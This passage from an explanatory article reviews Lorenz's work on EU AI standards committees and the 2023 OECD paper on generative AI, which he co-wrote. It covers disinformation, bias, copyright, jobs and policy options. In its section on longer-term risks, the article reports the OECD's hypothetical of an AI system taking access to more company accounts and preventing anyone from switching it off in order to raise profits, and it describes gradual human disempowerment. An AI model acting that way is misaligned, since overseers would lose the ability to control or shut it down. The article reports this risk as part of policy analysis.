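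Lorenz expected the standards to take years, which he thought would give diplomats time to learn about them. He also reported that the Commission expected the standards to be ready by the time the Act applied. They were not, so lawmakers postponed the rules. The delay is better evidence of the committees' importance than anything Lorenz could cite in 2021, because the committees' pace affected when companies must obey the law. The delay also means job applicants must wait longer for the Act's protection.

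More diplomats would probably not have helped JTC 21 finish sooner. Over 1,000 experts take part in its work, more than in any other technical committee at CEN and CENELEC, and they have to deal with fundamental rights as well as engineering.

### Who steers the committees now?

Governments did become more involved in AI standards, largely through the Commission. Hennessy and Mügge drew on more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews to study how the Commission influences the standards bodies. Some of its power comes from law, because only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI may write harmonised standards and the EU could in principle withdraw that right. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinational companies had gained more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all the interested parties. The EU then allowed only representatives of the national standards bodies to make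 decisions on standards that the Commission requests.

The Commission also helps to fund the three organisations and negotiates with them over each request before sending it. Once they have accepted a request, the Commission has no formal right to interfere with the content. But its digital department said it was involved in AI standards "much more than usual", with several officials following the discussions. Hennessy and Mügge also heard from two members of JTC 21 that officials had commented on drafts that did not fit the Act. They treat this cautiously because they had few sources and the meetings are confidential.

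Lorenz was therefore right to expect more political involvement. One Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that knowledge and good arguments, rather than political pressure, win in these committees, which is close to Lorenz's own advice. But the Commission departments involved were those responsible for industry and digital technology. They could write the request and decide whether the finished standard would have legal effect, powers that Lorenz could not give a foreign ministry. Hennessy and Mügge did not study national foreign ministries, so their findings don't show whether any followed his advice.

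They do share his worry about going too far, and they warn that the Commission's interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Campaigners, by contrast, complain that JTC 21 lacks transparency and that large technology companies have captured it. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up transparency with the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

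Diplomats could be most useful at the international level, where the Commission has much less control. The United States, China and Russia are among the countries represented at SC 42, which has 51 participating members and 26 observers. About 20 of its 82 published or planned standards overlap with JTC 21's programme and are due to contribute to harmonised standards. Negotiations at SC 42 can therefore affect what companies must do in Europe, although CEN and CENELEC can amend international standards before adopting them.

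Lorenz's plan to fund civil society would also need diplomatic help at ISO and IEC. Recognised European organisations have a right to join committees at CEN and CENELEC, and the EU already funds them. At ISO and IEC, the national members of each committee decide whom to admit, and some committees have turned down the European Trade Union Confederation. A grant would not change that, but European foreign ministries could ask other governments to encourage their national committees to vote to admit it.

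## What did he write for the OECD, and what does he do now?

In September 2023 the OECD, one of the political forums on Lorenz's 2020 map, published *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, with Lorenz as first author (Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, 2023). The paper described the problems that systems such as ChatGPT were creating for governments and how governments might respond. The OECD classes it as a working paper, and it was the first in the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers series.

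### A paper for the G7

The OECD had been working on generative AI since 2022. According to its *Generative AI Issues*, the OECD produced the 2023 paper to inform discussions among ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. G7 digital ministers had announced in April that they might discuss governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. In May the G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on governing AI, and asked the OECD to contribute.

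Lorenz's two co-authors worked at the OECD. Karine Perset headed its AI unit and ran its AI policy observatory and network of experts, according to the OECD's 2022 speaker profile, *Karine Perset*. Jamie Berryhill helped to review an earlier OECD paper, *AI Language Models*, whose acknowledgements list Berryhill as an OECD team member. Perset's slides for a June 2023 talk in Paris, *Generative AI and language models*, already covered bias, disinformation, the ownership of training data and upheaval in the labour market.

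It is therefore hard to find Lorenz's own opinions in the paper. The G7 ministers had named several of its subjects, and Perset had presented most of the rest three months before it came out. The OECD also treats the paper as its own work, and Plonk (2024), a deputy director there, called it "our report". Some passages, especially on jobs and standards, resemble what Lorenz had written at SNV, but that doesn't show he wrote them.

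### What counts as generative AI?

The OECD defines generative AI as a class of machine learning that can create new content, such as text, images, video or music. A model trained on pictures of cats can produce a picture of a cat that never existed. Perset explained that such models take an input and predict the next word or pixel. A chatbot writing a letter picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to pick the next one.

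Perset's slides list artificial faces and synthetic voices as generative AI, but exclude face recognition, cancer diagnosis and driverless vehicles. Much of Lorenz's earlier work concerned the second kind of system, which classifies things that already exist. A face recognition error mainly harms the person misidentified, but a false article or fake photograph can reach millions of people, including many who have never used the software that made it.

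Predicting a likely next word is also different from checking a fact. The OECD wrote in its summary of the paper (2023) that generative AI was not yet an entirely reliable source of information. Some experts at an OECD meeting on 31 May 2023 thought that a system built on probabilities could not always be accurate, according to the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023). They wanted evaluators to look at the overall quality of its output and the harm it might do.

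### Disinformation and bias

People were finding it harder to tell AI-generated content from human work, and *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* predicted that the damage would be worst on scientific questions such as vaccines and climate change, and in polarised politics. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the paper suggested that developers could build larger models, have models show their evidence and sources, watermark their output, or build systems that detect synthetic content (Griffiths, in *OECD paper on initial policy considerations for Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

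The first two remedies help mainly against honest mistakes. A larger model may get more facts right, and a reader can check a source, but neither stops someone who wants to produce false stories. Watermarks work only if developers add them and users cannot easily remove them. Detectors have to keep up with every improvement in the models. Lorenz and colleagues wrote that such measures were "widely expected to be insufficient".

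At the roundtable, some experts proposed labelling AI-generated content. A more sceptical participant gave the example of customer service, where an employee may write a reply alone, correct a machine's draft or send the draft unchanged, and it is hard to say at what point the reply needs a label. Others thought the main problem was how cheaply and quickly people could now make harmful content. They suggested that courts might have to punish organised disinformation more severely if it was made with generative AI.

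Lorenz and his co-authors were concerned that models copy prejudices from their training data, for instance by associating typical female names with roles traditionally given to women. They recommended more inclusive data, audits, research and fine-tuning through human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. But the OECD's summary also lists human feedback among the ways discrimination gets into these systems. Human feedback can reduce bias or add to it, depending on who gives it and what instructions they receive, so a government would learn very little by asking a company only whether it used the method.

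The roundtable experts added that language models were less accurate in languages other than English. Several governments were already trying to improve this. Perset's examples included a French project to build datasets in French, a plan for Welsh language technology, and SPEAKER, a German economics ministry project to develop a voice assistant "made in Germany".

### Who owns the training data and the results?

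Developers train generative models on huge amounts of material from the internet, including copyrighted work that they mostly have no permission to use. This raises the question of whether training infringes copyright and, if so, whether the law should make an exception for it. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, had already asked this in a May 2020 paper, as part of a list of eight issues.

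Who owns a model's output is a separate question. The OECD wrote in 2023 that most jurisdictions did not grant copyright to works that AI had generated autonomously, although a legal system could assign the rights to someone else, such as the programmer. If a publisher uses a model to make a book cover, an illustrator whose drawings were in the training data might have a claim against the model's developer, while the publisher might be unable to stop a competitor from copying the cover. It is hard to say whether a work was generated "autonomously" if someone revised their instructions dozens of times and then edited the result by hand, as many people do.

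The OECD expected common rules to be difficult because countries answered these questions differently. In its summary, it argued that legal systems would eventually have to recognise AI-generated works and the people involved in making them, but it did not choose between the interests of artists and developers.

### Jobs, again

The pages on work covered the subject with which Lorenz had started his career. The OECD reported that the occupations at highest risk of automation accounted for about 27 per cent of employment. Many workers feared losing their jobs to AI within ten years, especially those who already worked with it.

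Like the estimates Lorenz had examined in 2017, the 27 per cent figure measures how many people work in exposed occupations and does not predict how many will lose their jobs. The authors also thought AI could bring benefits by creating new tasks and demand for skills that complement it. But they noted that AI had become better at non-routine mental work, such as organising information, which could increase the exposure of highly skilled occupations. Lorenz had argued in 2017 that a long education alone no longer protected anyone, and generative AI supported that argument much better than the examples he had then.

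The OECD advised identifying gaps in skills, training workers, protecting their rights and reducing unfounded fears. This is vaguer than Lorenz's own proposals for German training policy. The roundtable experts had the more concrete idea of tracking job advertisements and wages on platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed. Falling wages in an occupation could be an early sign that machines were taking over its tasks. Lorenz had already warned that profiles on professional networks, a similar source, miss most low-paid work.

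One written contribution to the roundtable was about companies that redesign jobs to make them easier to automate. A shop assistant's job is hard to automate as a whole, so Amazon built a system that automates many parts of it and uses algorithms to manage the workers who do the rest. The contributor warned that such changes had often lowered pay and worsened working conditions. Counting lost jobs would not measure this harm, because the shop still employs people.

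### Longer-term risks

The OECD also feared a vicious circle in the near term, in which models learn from the output of earlier models. If a chatbot makes a factual mistake and websites publish it, developers may collect those websites as training data, and the next model may repeat the mistake. The OECD was also worried about surveillance, censorship and the environmental impact of computing.

The most speculative part concerned systems that act more independently. According to the OECD's *Risks and Unknowns*, future models might seek power or pursue hidden sub-goals to achieve their main objective. For example, a system told to raise a company's profits might try to get access to more of the company's accounts, or to prevent anyone from switching it off, because both would make the task easier. The OECD acknowledged that researchers fiercely debated such risks. Its example of AI agents,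 a research project set in a simulated world like that of the video game The Sims, now looks dated.

It also covered the risk of "collective disempowerment", a slow loss of human control over decisions that could happen even if no AI system ever sought power. A bank might let software recommend which loans to grant, then let it decide the simple cases, and finally have too few experienced employees left to question its decisions. Since nothing dramatic happens at any stage, regulators who wait for an accident may react too late.

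### What could governments do?

Lorenz and colleagues described regulation, ethics frameworks, technical standards, audits and strategies for releasing models as possible responses. They did not rank them, at least in the parts that the OECD and Burges Salmon summarised. This is understandable, since the OECD's 38 member countries were already taking different approaches. Perset's slides from June 2023 show the EU preparing a law on AI, the United Kingdom relying on its existing regulators, and the United States working on risk frameworks and voluntary codes.

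A list of options is of limited help in deciding, for example, how to release a model. A company can let outsiders send questions to its model over the internet while keeping the model secret. The roundtable experts complained that this prevents independent evaluation, because evaluators cannot examine the model or its training data. If the company publishes the whole model, evaluators can study it properly, but so can people who want to misuse it, and the company cannot take it back. Some experts therefore wanted regulators, researchers and campaign groups to test powerful models before release. Others wanted developers to provide evidence that their products worked and that they had reduced the risks, as makers of digital health technology do.

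They also disagreed about how strict governments should be. In written contributions, one expert warned against letting "panic" about AI replace flexible regulation, while another called for mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts spoke under the Chatham House Rule, so none of these views can be traced to a named person.

Of these responses, Lorenz knew standards best. The roundtable experts considered standards crucial but thought they rarely reflected global values, a concern close to his own in 2021. A government looking for practical advice on standards would still have got more from his SNV brief than from the OECD's list.

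### What has changed since 2023?

The OECD's economic estimates have become more detailed. In 2023 it cited projections that generative AI could raise global output by 7 per cent over ten years, or about 0.7 per cent a year. The OECD (2025) later estimated that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries where exposure to AI is high and adoption is widespread. It projected gains up to 50 per cent smaller in several other G7 economies.

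The older figures cover generative AI and world output, while the newer ones cover AI in general and output per worker in particular countries. In a speech at the AI Impact Summit in India, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, gave a figure of up to one percentage point a year across the OECD and G20 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*.

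The OECD has also studied the market for generative AI. Price (2025), in *Three New AI-Related White Papers From OECD*, reports that the OECD found that prices for a given quality were falling and the number of suppliers was growing, but that data, computing power and skills could be bottlenecks. Lorenz and Saslow had used almost the same inputs to compare AI companies in 2019.

The Hiroshima Process has produced a reporting system that lets developers of advanced AI publish how they manage risks. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* presents it as a way to make companies' measures easier to compare. The OECD published a working paper on the first responses in September 2025. Participation is voluntary, so companies with the weakest safeguards can choose not to report.

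The OECD later outlined 66 possible policies for addressing the longer-term risks. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, they include clear rules on liability, restrictions on AI systems that cross "red lines", and research on alignment and interpretability. These are much more specific than the responses in the 2023 paper.

### Where does Lorenz work now?

The September 2023 paper is the most recent dated public record of Lorenz's work, and the only OECD publication known to name him as an author. Interface lists him as a former team member but gives no leaving date. He probably left after his brief on standards came out in August 2021, but the OECD paper does not show whether he had left by 2023.

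ITIF still describes him as a project director at SNV, but that profile accompanies a January 2019 event and is out of date. No known public source lists his current position.
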